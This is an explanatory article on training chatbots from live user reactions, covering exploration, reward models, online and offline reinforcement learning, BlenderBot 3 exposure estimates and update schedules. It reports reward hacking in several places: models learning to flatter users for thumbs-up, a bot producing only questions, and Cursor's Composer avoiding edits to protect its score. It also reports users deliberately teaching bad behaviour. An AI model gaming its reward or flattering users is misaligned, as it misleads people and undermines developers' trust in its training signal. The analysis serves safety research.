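# Training Chatbots on Live Users: How Unwanted Replies Reach People and How to Prevent It

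## How a chatbot learns from its users, and the three ways this can harm them

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network on a large body of writing and then adjust it so that its replies suit the people who use it. Much of this adjustment relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries an action, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The scores usually come from paid raters or from a second model that imitates them, but a company with many users can also record how they react to its chatbot's replies and use those reactions as scores.

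Live learning is training in which a model is scored on its replies to real users and the updated model soon goes back to users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, this way because developers can simulate a computer for the model to practise on much more easily than they can simulate the person giving it instructions. But the users who supply the scores also receive whatever the model produces while it learns. Some of this will be unwanted replies, which the deployer would not have chosen to send because they are harmful, offensive, false, manipulative or nonsensical.

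### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user writes, "My brother is opening a café. Should I put my savings into it?" and the model has only three possible replies. It assigns a 70% probability to a cautious reply that suggests looking at the brother's accounts first, 25% to a flattering reply that tells the user to go ahead because they clearly have an eye for business, and 5% to an insulting reply that says only a fool would ask a chatbot.

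*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard vocabulary. The *state* is the situation in which the system acts, here the conversation so far. The *action* is the reply. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, so the three percentages are the policy for this one question. The *reward* is a number based on the user's reaction. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward expected over a whole conversation, often giving later rewards less weight.

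Say the model draws the flattering reply and the user presses thumbs-up. Count a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. A basic method, the policy gradient, compares this reward $r$ with a baseline $b$, such as the average reward, and changes the model's weights $\theta$ (its adjustable numbers) accordingly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{reply}\mid\text{conversation})$$

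Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The gradient term is the direction that makes this reply likelier. A reward above the baseline moves the weights that way, and a reward below it moves them the opposite way. To get numbers out of the example, give each reply one adjustable score, turn the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling, and set the baseline at 0.5 and the step size at 1, which is far too large for real use. A single rating then has these effects (rounded):

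| Reply | Before | After a thumbs-up for flattery | After a thumbs-up for the insult | After a thumbs-down for the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 54% | 62% | 76% |
| Flattering | 25% | 40% | 28% | 22% |
| Insult | 5% | 5% | 10% | 2% |

In the first case, the cautious reply becomes less likely even though nobody disliked it. The update also doesn't depend on whether the café is a good investment.

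A real model chooses among far more than three replies. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as a separate action and the text before it as the state, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) calculate in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a length of 100 give 30,000<sup>100</sup> possible outputs. The user sees and can rate only one of them, and often doesn't rate it. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) notes that real users are reluctant to give explicit feedback, meaning deliberate ratings. Developers therefore also use implicit feedback, which they infer from what the user writes or does next.

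If the chatbot always gave its most likely reply, every user would get the cautious answer and nobody would learn how well the other replies work. *Exploration* means trying replies whose value is not yet known, to learn from the result. A chatbot can explore by drawing replies at random according to their probabilities, so about one user in twenty who asks about the café would get the insult. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) likens exploration to the randomisation in a medical trial, with the chatbot's engineers as the experimenters. According to the paper, the stakes are often lower in chat than in healthcare, provided that the chat does not involve major life advice, but the café question is a request for such advice.

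Having a person judge every reply is usually too expensive, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) points out, so developers commonly build a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a reply. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic built theirs by showing paid crowdworkers two replies at each step of a conversation and recording their choices. A reward model could score all three café replies without anyone reading the insult. But its scores are predictions, and Bai and colleagues found their model less reliable for high-scoring replies, probably because its training data contained few of them.

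After an update, the team saves the new weights as a *checkpoint*, a version it can test, release or restore. If Monday's checkpoint wrote the flattering reply and the team uses the thumbs-up to adjust that same checkpoint, the data are *on-policy*. If the model has changed by Thursday and the team still trains on Monday's conversation, the data are *off-policy*, as is anything written by another model or a person. Monday's ratings cover the replies that Monday's model tended to give, so they may not cover a reply that Thursday's model tends to give. Cursor collects conversations and trains, tests and releases a new Composer checkpoint in about five hours, partly to keep its data on-policy or nearly so.

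### What "online" means

Many papers on human feedback describe their training as "online", but this usually does not mean that the model learns from people on the internet. Levine and colleagues call reinforcement learning online when the policy keeps gathering new experience from its environment during training, and offline when it trains on a fixed dataset. For a chatbot, that environment is often a reward model instead of a person. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) counts training as online if the model receives feedback on new replies during training, whether that feedback comes from the true source of preferences or from an approximation to it.

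In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use an online method that draws replies from the current policy but scores them with a model fitted to the same stored comparisons that their offline method uses, so it involves no new human judgement. They stress that this differs greatly from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the system has access to the true reward.

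*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) treats online and offline training as two ends of a scale. One copy of the model generated replies while another trained, and the researchers varied how often the generating copy received the latest weights. Copying the weights after every training step is online, never copying them is offline, and anything between is "semi-online". The prompts came from a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, but the new replies went to a reward model, not to the people who wrote the prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares replies, the win rate was 27% before training, 53% after offline training, 82% with weights copied every ten steps and 83% with weights copied at every step. Fresh samples therefore helped a great deal, and the researchers got nearly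 all of the benefit without updating at every step or sending any replies to the public.

Bai and colleagues came closer to live learning. Roughly once a week, they retrained the reward model and the policy on new comparisons and gave the new versions to crowdworkers. They called this "iterated online" training but acknowledged that their use of the term was unconventional, since they trained a new model each round instead of continually updating one. The crowdworkers could encounter unwanted replies, but they were paid, and the researchers had warned them about upsetting content.

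Some authors use "online learning" to mean learning from the public. *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses the term for a product-recommending agent that keeps refining its policy during live deployment. Zhao and colleagues distinguish on-policy from off-policy training by which model wrote the training text, and online from offline training by whether new interaction continues during training. Neither distinction specifies whether a member of the public read the text.

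### Three routes to harm

When members of the public do receive the replies, exploration is the most direct source of harm. The program draws the insult, the user presses thumbs-down, and the insult's probability falls from 5% to 2%. The loop has worked as intended, but the user has still read an insult. Cleaner feedback or a better reward would not have prevented this, because both affect the model only after the user has seen the reply. Sending fewer untried replies would have helped. The number sent depends on how often the team updates the model, how many conversations it exposes to each version, whether it trains from logs instead, and which replies it blocks before they reach anyone.

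Users can also teach the model bad behaviour. Suppose the person who gets the insult belongs to a group that wants to corrupt the chatbot, and presses thumbs-up. In the toy example, this doubles the insult's probability, so later users are more likely to receive it. Microsoft's Tay, which the company took offline after it posted racial slurs, is the usual example. A user who presses thumbs-up by accident, or because they misread the reply, has the same effect. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives this danger as a reason to collect conversations first and to train and test away from users. The decision that affects this danger most is which feedback to trust.

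Sincere feedback can also mislead the model and harm users. The user who gave the flattering reply a thumbs-up meant it, but the reward reflects only that the user was pleased, not what happens to their savings a year later. In the toy example, two such ratings in a row raise the probability of the flattering reply from 25% to 54%. Over many conversations, the model learns that pleasing or manipulating people earns reward. Removing hostile and careless raters doesn't fix this, so the team has to change what it rewards.

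This is a case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jaques and colleagues saw a crude form of it in a model rewarded for asking questions, which produced only questions and made every sentence as long as the program allowed. At Cursor, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made to users' code. Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its score. These cases are evidence for reward hacking, but since neither involves flattery, they don't show how often it makes chatbots flatter users. Tang and colleagues measured reward hacking more generally. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, a separate judge model rated its replies better at first and then worse, in both online and offline training.

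The routes feed one another. If the program had never tried the flattering reply, no user could have rewarded it.

A chatbot that never learns from its users harms people too. With its weights frozen, the café model still sends the insult to one user in twenty. But that rate doesn't change, so last month's test results still apply to this month's model. The team could also have the program always give its most likely reply, which would remove the insult in this example without reducing learning, since the model isn't learning anyway. Under live learning, users' reactions today change the replies users receive tomorrow. The team accepts some insults from exploration in order to gather information. But insults learned from pranksters and flattery learned from grateful users are errors created by the training itself, and they reach everyone who talks to the next checkpoint.

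### Two early warnings

Researchers recognised much of this before the current generation of chatbots existed. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) defined safe behaviour as behaviour with no offensive or harmful effects on the people in the conversation, and warned that developers may be unable to validate a system offline if it learns in real time. An offline test covers only the weights the model had when it was tested. The next update depends on conversations that have not happened yet, and after that update the test result no longer describes the model in use.

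They worried particularly that exploration could be fatal in critical settings, such as giving medical advice or talking to someone who is driving. They added that a badly specified reward could be catastrophic, "especially in agents that learn in real time". Because absolute guarantees of safety looked impractical or impossible, they proposed conditional ones, which involve training a model to predict unsafe replies and then putting an upper limit on the probability that the chatbot produces a reply the model would flag. Such a guarantee does not cover unsafe replies that the model fails to flag, which might include telling someone to put their savings into a café.

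Henderson and colleagues made an argument about live learning but did not test it. Their experiments covered other topics, such as bias and privacy. The argument applies in full only to a model that changes continuously. A team that freezes each checkpoint and tests it before release, as Cursor does within its five-hour cycle, can validate the model it releases, but only for the problems its tests cover.

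Kreutzer and colleagues wrote about language systems already in commercial use, drawing mostly on evidence from machine translation, and called updating them online "too risky". Some feedback is hostile, inappropriate or unrepresentative. A system can also misread sincere feedback, for instance by crediting the wrong part of an output. A café user who answers "ugh" may be annoyed with the brother rather than the reply. Even people who are trying to judge well disagree. In one translation study they describe, agreement between raters was 0.51 on a five-point scale and 0.39 for choices between two translations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, even after the researchers had filtered out unreliable raters and disputed items. Ratings from an e-commerce site's translation logs were too noisy for a system to learn from them at all.

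Their alternative was to store the ratings and train on them later, and they acknowledged its main difficulty. Commercial systems give only the most likely reply to avoid showing users inferior ones, so the logs contain little of the variety that training needs. For example, ten thousand café conversations that all ended in the cautious reply provide no direct evidence about any other reply.

Five years later, the experiments in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) still used a fixed set of user conversations, though the paper predicts major gains from a deployed model that keeps updating on its own interactions. Cursor already trains a model this way. Its feedback typically arrives within an hour of a suggested edit and comes from programmers who can check whether the code works. But someone who asks a general chatbot about a café may press thumbs-up within seconds and not find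 out for years whether the advice was good.

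## Estimating how many unwanted replies users will see, and choosing how often to update

A chatbot has to send users a bad reply to learn from them that it is bad. Scoring replies with a reward model largely avoids showing users bad replies. Training generalises, so a chatbot that receives enough complaints about one insult will probably produce fewer insults of other kinds, and it does not have to send every possible insult to learn to avoid them.

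A reward model also needs people to judge replies, because it learns from those judgements. But each judgement then helps it score any number of new replies.

The number of unwanted replies users see during live training depends on how often the model produces them at the start and how many it must send before training corrects the problem.

### Early systems that started at random

*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) describes a telephone system that learned from its callers how to give information about some 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. At each turn, its policy chose one of eleven basic actions, and other software turned the choice into speech. The policy began by choosing at random, and the researchers updated it after every call.

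They recruited 252 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television. After each call, the caller pressed 1 for success or 0 for failure. A success earned the policy 20 points, minus one for each turn it took.

An early caller asked whether a pub allowed children, and the system gave the pub's phone number. When the caller tried to say goodbye, the system asked them to confirm that they wanted a French restaurant. About a week later, it handled a similar request without trouble.

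The trial lasted 24 days. For comparison, the researchers also tested the random policy and a policy that they had trained beforehand on a simulated caller:

| Policy | Calls | Callers reported success | System gave everything the task required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 114 | 36.3% | 17.7% |
| Learning from callers | 2,960 | 76.9% | 53.8% |
| Trained on a simulated caller | 466 | 85.7% | 63.7% |

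After 680 calls, the learning policy's success rate was no longer significantly different from that of the simulator-trained policy.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many extra calls failed during live learning. Callers reported failure in about 680 of the 2,960 calls. At the simulator-trained policy's rate, about 420 would have failed, so there were roughly 260 extra failures. Counting only fully completed tasks as successes raises the estimate to about 290. Not all of these extra failures came from exploration, because the speech recogniser also made slightly more errors during the learning trial.

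The longer trial also exposed a problem with the ratings. Success rose and fell in a cycle of around 1,500 calls instead of levelling off. Callers wrongly reported success in 26% of incomplete tasks under the random policy, 57% during live learning and 68% with the simulator-trained policy. They easily recognised failure when the system behaved absurdly, but as it became more sensible they noticed less of what it had left out. Modern chatbots sound sensible from the first message, so their users' ratings may have the same problem.

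Gašić and colleagues also made exploration less risky. A common method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the best estimated value but otherwise picks one at random, even if experience has already shown that action to be bad. Their system instead estimated each action's value and how uncertain that estimate was. At every turn, it drew one plausible value for each action and took the action with the highest draw.

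Suppose three actions have estimated values of 12, 11 and 2, with standard deviations of 1, 4 and 1. The second action's sampled value is higher than the first's in about 40% of draws, so the system keeps testing it. The third action's is almost never the highest, but an ε-greedy system that explores on 10% of its turns would still take that action about once in thirty turns.

Two years later, the group tested a refined version in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*. Gašić, Breslin and colleagues found in simulation that drawing values earned significantly more reward than ε-greedy during training, although the finished policies differed little. They considered this valuable because poor and unpredictable behaviour during training could distress real users. They also trained only on calls where the caller's rating agreed with an automatic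 check of the task, which left 1,081 of 1,274 calls. This time learning was smooth, and after about 1,000 calls with real people the policy succeeded in 96.8% of test calls, against 93.5% and 91.2% for policies trained on 10,000 and 100,000 simulated calls. Training with people therefore improved the policy in ways that training in the simulator had not, and a team that chooses not to learn from users gives up that gain.

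The stakes were low in both trials because the system had only eleven or sixteen possible actions. It could waste a caller's time but could not insult anyone, and it could try every action within a few calls. A language model can produce almost any text, and its worst replies may be so rare that nobody sees one until it has sent many messages.

### How many bad messages a fluent chatbot sends

Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 is a large-scale example. Meta put the pretrained model, which had 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2.76 million messages that the chatbot sent between 5 August and 17 November 2022. Three paid raters judged each message in a sample, and the majority decided. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if an automatic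 safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise.

Multiplying the raters' percentages by the number of messages gives an estimate for the whole period:

| Conversations | Bot messages | Judged inappropriate | Estimated inappropriate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,962,639 | 0.59% | 11,600 |
| Adversarial | 799,604 | 2.4% | 19,200 |
| Both | 2,762,243 | 1.1% | 30,800 |

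That is about 290 inappropriate messages a day. They appeared on average once in every 14 standard conversations and once in every three adversarial ones. Users flagged fewer than 3,000 messages as inappropriate, so a team that relied on flags would have seen less than a tenth of them.

The total is approximate because it is based on only about 70 bot messages that raters found inappropriate, out of about 13,000 messages they judged, roughly half of which came from the bot. Sampling error alone could move the total by a quarter in either direction. Some of the people in adversarial conversations were presumably trying to get an inappropriate reply, and it may have done them little harm. But the bot already had a safety classifier that replaced replies it judged unsafe, so the 30,800 are those that got past it. "Inappropriate" is also a narrow category. The raters judged 16.9% of the bot's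 messages bad for some reason, which comes to about 467,000, including some 166,000 that made no sense.

BlenderBot 3's weights were fixed while it produced these messages, so the 30,800 are a baseline for exposure without live learning. Recording users' reactions does not by itself increase exposure, because the model would have sent the same replies anyway. Exposure rises above the baseline when the team makes the model's choices more random to see a wider range of replies, or keeps randomness that it would otherwise have switched off. It also rises if training teaches the model something bad, and falls below the baseline if training corrects faults.

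Nobody appears to have measured the balance for a general chatbot. A direct test would assign some users to a chatbot that learns from them and others to a frozen copy, then have independent raters judge samples of both groups' conversations. The Cambridge trials come closest, but they measured failed restaurant searches. Cursor compared versions of its coding model on live users, but this measured how finished updates affected programmers, not the harm from exploration in conversation.

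Such a test would not need to be very large. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a standard approximation for the number of judged messages in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the average of the two groups' rates and $d$ is the difference between them. To detect a doubling from BlenderBot 3's 1.1% to 2.2%, raters would have to judge about 2,100 messages per group. To detect a rise to 1.3%, they would have to judge about 47,000. Both figures are somewhat too low, because messages from the same conversation resemble one another. The absence of a measurement is therefore hard to excuse for large effects and easier to understand for small ones, although 0.2 percentage points of BlenderBot 3's traffic would have been about 5,500 messages.

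### What ten ratings cost

The same data show how many people must receive a bad reply before the team has a usable amount of feedback on it. BlenderBot 3's users rated about 4.5% of its messages, counting both thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If they rate some kind of bad reply at this average rate, collecting ten ratings of it takes about

$$\frac{10}{0.045} \approx 220$$

sendings. Chance makes the number vary, mostly between 110 and 380. For the café insult, this means insulting about 220 people. Since the model insults one café user in twenty, it would take around 4,400 café conversations.

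The number of people who receive a bad reply before its tenth rating arrives doesn't depend on how often the bot sends it. That number is 220 whether the reply makes up one message in a hundred or one in ten thousand. But the rarer reply remains in the model far longer, because the bot has to send 2.2 million messages, rather than 22,000, before 220 people receive it. That is most of what BlenderBot 3 sent in fifteen weeks.

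The flags for inappropriate messages give no sign that users rate bad replies more often than ordinary ones. If users did, fewer bad replies would have to reach them to collect the same number of ratings. Paid raters called nearly half of the flagged messages good. If the rest were inappropriate, users flagged only about 4% of the inappropriate messages they received, so they received about 250 for every ten they correctly flagged.

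Paying people to rate every reply changes how many replies they see per judgement. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers chose between two replies at every turn, so they usually saw about twenty replies for every ten judgements.

Another way to get more from each sending is to learn from what users write next, since many more people continue a conversation than press a button. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows the model the user's follow-up message and uses the difference between the reply it would then have given and the one it gave as the training signal, so no rating is needed. If half of all follow-ups were informative, ten lessons would take twenty sendings instead of 220, but it is uncertain how many are informative. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) warns that a follow-up may give no reliable basis for a lasting change, or may call for several changes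 that each apply only under certain conditions. A café user who writes "shorter, please" may want a shorter answer this time and not in every later conversation about money.

### Choosing how often to update

The update schedule determines how long the team has to inspect a new version and how old its training data gets. The table below compares five schedules. The last two columns are for a hypothetical chatbot with BlenderBot 3's traffic of about 26,000 messages a day and a new fault that affects one message in a thousand.

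| Schedule | What the team can inspect before release | Age of the data | Messages per version | Faulty replies per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, after every conversation | The training method, but not the model it will produce | Minutes | A few dozen at most | Fewer than 1 |
| New checkpoint every five hours | Results of automated tests | Hours | 5,500 | 5 or 6 |
| Weekly rounds | Automated tests and some conversations with human testers | Days | 184,000 | 184 |
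| A batch every fifteen weeks | Long trials, including attempts to provoke bad replies | Months | 2.8 million | 2,800 |
| No user data, new version every fifteen weeks | The same as for a batch | No data from this chatbot's users | 2.8 million | 2,800 |

The last column makes the fast schedules look safer than they are. A new version inherits the old one's weights, along with any faults that training doesn't happen to correct. In five hours, the fault reaches five or six people, and most likely none of them rates it. If 4.5% of the people who see it rate it, ten ratings take about eight days to arrive on any schedule. By then, a team that releases a version every five hours will have released about forty more, each built on the faulty one. The ten ratings will be easy to overlook among the nearly 5,000 thumbs-down the team has received for other reasons, and if the fault is flattery, the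 ten will be thumbs-up instead.

Frequent updates make more sense with more traffic. At a hundred times BlenderBot 3's volume, ten ratings arrive in about two hours. Cursor releases checkpoints within hours and trains each one on billions of tokens of user interactions. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy enough to need such large batches. Cursor also reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step of training Tab, its model for suggesting code as a programmer types. A small service that copied this schedule would collect too little data for each update and would train mostly on noise.

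Updating slowly can also expose users to more unwanted replies. Suppose an update would halve BlenderBot 3's rate of inappropriate messages. Each day of delay would then let through about 145 more of them, and a delay of fifteen weeks about 15,000. Xu and colleagues did improve the chatbot by training a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on the recorded conversations. Raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, against 85.3% for the original. The team therefore has to judge whether a week of testing is likely to catch faults that would do more harm than a week without the improvement. Detecting a doubling of a 1.1% failure rate takes only a few thousand judged messages. A team can judge that many within a week, but hardly within five hours unless it uses a classifier.

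The usual argument against waiting longer between updates is staleness, the gap between the old data and what the current policy writes. Bai and colleagues made an early attempt to deal with it in 2022 by updating their models weekly for about five weeks. They trained each new reward model on both old and new comparisons. Because reinforcement learning narrows the range of replies a model gives, they kept several versions in use at once to preserve some variety.

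To check whether fresh data helped, they trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One contained only comparisons from the original model. The other was split equally among original comparisons, comparisons from the weekly rounds, and comparisons of replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The experiment supports using data from better models, but it can't separate the effect of weekly updating from that of the picked replies. It also has little bearing on safety, because the 22,000 comparisons from the weekly rounds were all about helpfulness and none came from attempts to provoke harm.

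Lanchantin and colleagues succeeded with a reward model while copying weights only occasionally, which also weakens the case for frequent updates. If their result carries over, a team can generate fresh replies in-house and use users' reactions less often, to check and correct the reward model. Weekly or slower updates therefore seem better for a general chatbot with moderate traffic. The case for updating within hours is strongest where traffic is heavy and users can quickly tell a good reply from a bad one, as programmers often can.

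### Whether real users received the updated model

Several papers from 2026 propose that chatbots learn after deployment, though their titles can suggest that this has already happened. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop in which a model works for users, writes notes on what it has learned from their environment, and trains until it behaves as if it had the notes in front of it. The developers then release the new version and repeat the process. The experiments used two text games in place of users, one about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole and one about pushing a box to a target. Success rose over successive rounds, but no person received a reply. The simulated lake also gives clearer and more consistent feedback than people do.

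The August shopping study, *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), came closer to real users by using conversations with Jingyan, a shopping assistant that the retailer JD.com runs. The researchers rewarded a model for ranking near the top the product that the customer eventually bought, and then trained it on customers' follow-up remarks. On conversations held back from training, the purchased product appeared among the model's first ten recommendations 89% of the time, up from 61%. Another language model judged that the trained model's revised replies resolved the customer's complaint in 60% of cases, up from about 55%.

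The researchers say their method supports periodic updating, but their conversations came from a fixed period and they report no tests of the retrained model with customers. One of their examples suggests why a live test could turn out differently. A customer wanted only clothes that could arrive that day, and the original assistant listed sets that would arrive the next day. The retrained model recommended sets from two of the same brands and said express delivery was available, and the judge approved the reply. The listings are abbreviated, so these may have been different products. If they were the same, the judge approved a false delivery promise, which a real customer would have discovered by that evening.

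Users did receive the updated model in a study of code completion at Tencent. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded the code that programmers left in their files after accepting, changing or ignoring a suggestion, and trained the model to suggest that final code directly. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted in live use rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, so they still turned down nearly two in three. That is tolerable in a code editor, where a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion and keep typing.

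## Training from logged conversations instead of live ones

Offline reinforcement learning lets a team learn from users' reactions without changing the model those users are talking to. The team trains a new model on recorded conversations, and can test it and discard it if training went wrong, before the public receives any of its replies. But the new model can't try out replies on users while it learns, so if it misjudges how they would react to a reply that isn't in the recordings, nothing corrects the error. Much of the technical work on offline methods is meant to limit how far such errors affect what the model learns.

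### From recording to release

Jaques and colleagues went through the procedure with chatbots for casual conversation:

1. Host fixed models. The researchers trained more than 40 chatbots of different designs on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, and put them on a website.
2. Log the conversations. The site recorded 46,061 exchanges, each a user's message and the bot's reply, along with any upvotes and downvotes.
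3. Clean the log. They removed one-character messages, profanity and invalid input, which left 45,179 exchanges.
4. Compute rewards afterwards. They calculated 30 candidate scores from the text, such as how cheerful the user's next message was or whether it contained "ha" or "lol". They kept eight that tended to be higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones.
5. Train. Each new bot took about half an hour on one graphics card.
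6. Test. The researchers chatted with three saved versions of each bot and kept the best. Then 80 paid raters talked to the chosen bots for at least six turns each.
7. Release. The study ended with the paid raters, but a company would send the version that passed to its users.

Hosting 40 different bots also gave the log some of the variety that Kreutzer and colleagues found lacking in commercial logs. Using many fixed models is a form of exploration too, since some users receive worse replies than the best bot would have given them. Unlike in live exploration, the team can test every model before hosting it.

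The cleaning step removed only 882 exchanges, just under 2% of the log, mainly to keep the bots from picking up users' bad language, as Microsoft's Tay had. A profanity filter doesn't catch a polite message that rewards a false answer.

Computing rewards afterwards is also safer, because the team can drop a badly chosen reward and train again on the same logged conversations. In live learning, such a reward has already changed the replies by the time the team notices the problem. Jaques and colleagues dropped conversation length as a reward because upvoted replies did not score higher on it.

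### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed log

The researchers started from Q-learning. This method estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is the total reward to expect from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. In their bots, the action was the next token, from a vocabulary of 20,000. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards a target, in what is known as the Bellman update:

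$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum represents making the best choices from $s'$ onward.

The Q-learning update needs only a recorded state, action, reward and next state, so it can be run on logs from any model. The problem is that the update takes a maximum over every possible action in the next state, including actions that the log never shows there.

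Suppose a log of café conversations holds 9,000 cautious replies with an average reward of 0.6, 1,000 flattering ones with an average of 0.7, and no insults. The network still produces a value for the insult by extrapolating from other text. If that value is 0.9, the maximum selects it. Training then raises the value of whatever led to this point in the conversation, and the finished policy sends the insult. An *extrapolation error* is a wrong estimate like this one, for a reply that the logged data hardly contains.

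The errors don't have to lean upwards to do damage, because the maximum picks out the ones that do. If all 20,000 tokens were equally good and each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be about 4 too high. The excess then spreads backwards through the conversation. If the maximum adds an error $e$ at every step, the estimates end up too high by

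$$\gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \gamma^3 e + \dots = \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount of 0.5, which Jaques and colleagues used, this equals $e$. With a discount of 0.99, it is 99 times $e$.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) points out that the same optimism is useful when a system can explore. It leads the system to try actions with uncertain values, and the results correct the estimates. In the café, a thumbs-down would lower the insult's value. Offline, no user receives the insult during training, so no feedback corrects the value and it stays at 0.9.

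### Way Off-Policy learning

The 2019 paper introduced a method called Way Off-Policy learning, which the 2020 study tested on the larger log. It uses the Q-learning update but makes the estimates more pessimistic and keeps the policy close to an existing language model.

Training starts with two copies of a pretrained language model. One becomes the Q-network, which learns the values. The other becomes the target network, which is updated slowly to match the Q-network and provides the value estimates for the next step.

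The researchers make those estimates pessimistic with dropout, which switches off a random part of a network. They run the target network five times with different parts switched off and take the lowest of the five values. Suppose the values are 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 for a well-covered reply, and 2.0, −0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 0.1 for a rare one. The rare reply has the higher average, 0.78 against 0.56, but the lower minimum, so the method ranks the well-covered reply higher. This works only where the runs give different values. If all five values for the insult are too high by the same amount, the minimum is too high as well.

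The other change is a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from a reference model, here the pretrained language model. Write $q$ for the probabilities that the new policy gives to whole sequences of tokens, $p$ for those of the reference model, and $r$ for the reward. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]/c - D_{KL}[q\,\|\,p], \qquad D_{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \sum_x q(x)\,\big(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big)$$

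The constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. A large $c$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets the reward dominate. For each token, this amounts to dividing the reward by $c$, adding $\log p$ and subtracting $\log q$. The $\log p$ term penalizes implausible text, subtracting 2.3 for a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 10% and 9.2 for one with a probability of 0.01%. The $-\log q$ term rewards the policy for keeping some variety.

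The researchers tested two versions. KL-control Q keeps the maximum in the update, while KL-control Ψ replaces it with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the values, a softer function that reduces the influence of a single overestimate.

### How much a KL penalty holds back

A one-step example shows what the penalty does to an error. Treat a whole reply as a single action. The policy that maximises the objective gives each reply $a$ the probability

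$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/c}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{r(b)/c}}$$

so it multiplies the reference model's probability by $e^{r/c}$ and rescales. Suppose the reference model sends some unwanted reply 0.1% of the time, all replies deserve the same reward, and training has overestimated this one by 1. Its probability becomes:

| $c$ | Probability of the unwanted reply |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
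| 0.5 | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

Without a penalty, the policy would send the reply every time. With $c = 1$, the same mistake nearly triples a small probability, and with $c = 0.1$, almost every user receives the reply. The penalty is therefore a soft limit. The policy can still send any reply to which the reference model gives a nonzero probability, and a large enough error outweighs any fixed penalty. Jaques and colleagues used $c = 2$, but that value is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $c$.

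The penalty also preserves harmful replies that the reference model already gives. The café model insults one user in twenty. If the reward doesn't distinguish the insult from the other replies, the best policy keeps it at 5%. Even an accurate reward only partly removes it when the penalty is strong. If the insult gets a reward of 0 and both other replies get 1, the insult's probability falls to 3.1% at $c = 2$ and 1.9% at $c = 1$. It nearly vanishes at $c = 0.1$, but at that setting an overestimate of 1 raised the other unwanted reply's probability to 96%. A team that doesn't trust its reward needs a strong penalty, which makes sense only if the reference model's own replies are acceptable.

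### What the trials found

The 80 raters scored each bot from 1 to 7 on each of quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total of 5 to 35. The "reaction score" below combines signs of enjoyment in what people wrote to each bot, such as laughter and positive sentiment, and is standardised so that 0 is the average.

| Bot | Total rating | Fluency | Diversity | Reaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
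| Supervised baseline, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 | 3.83 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
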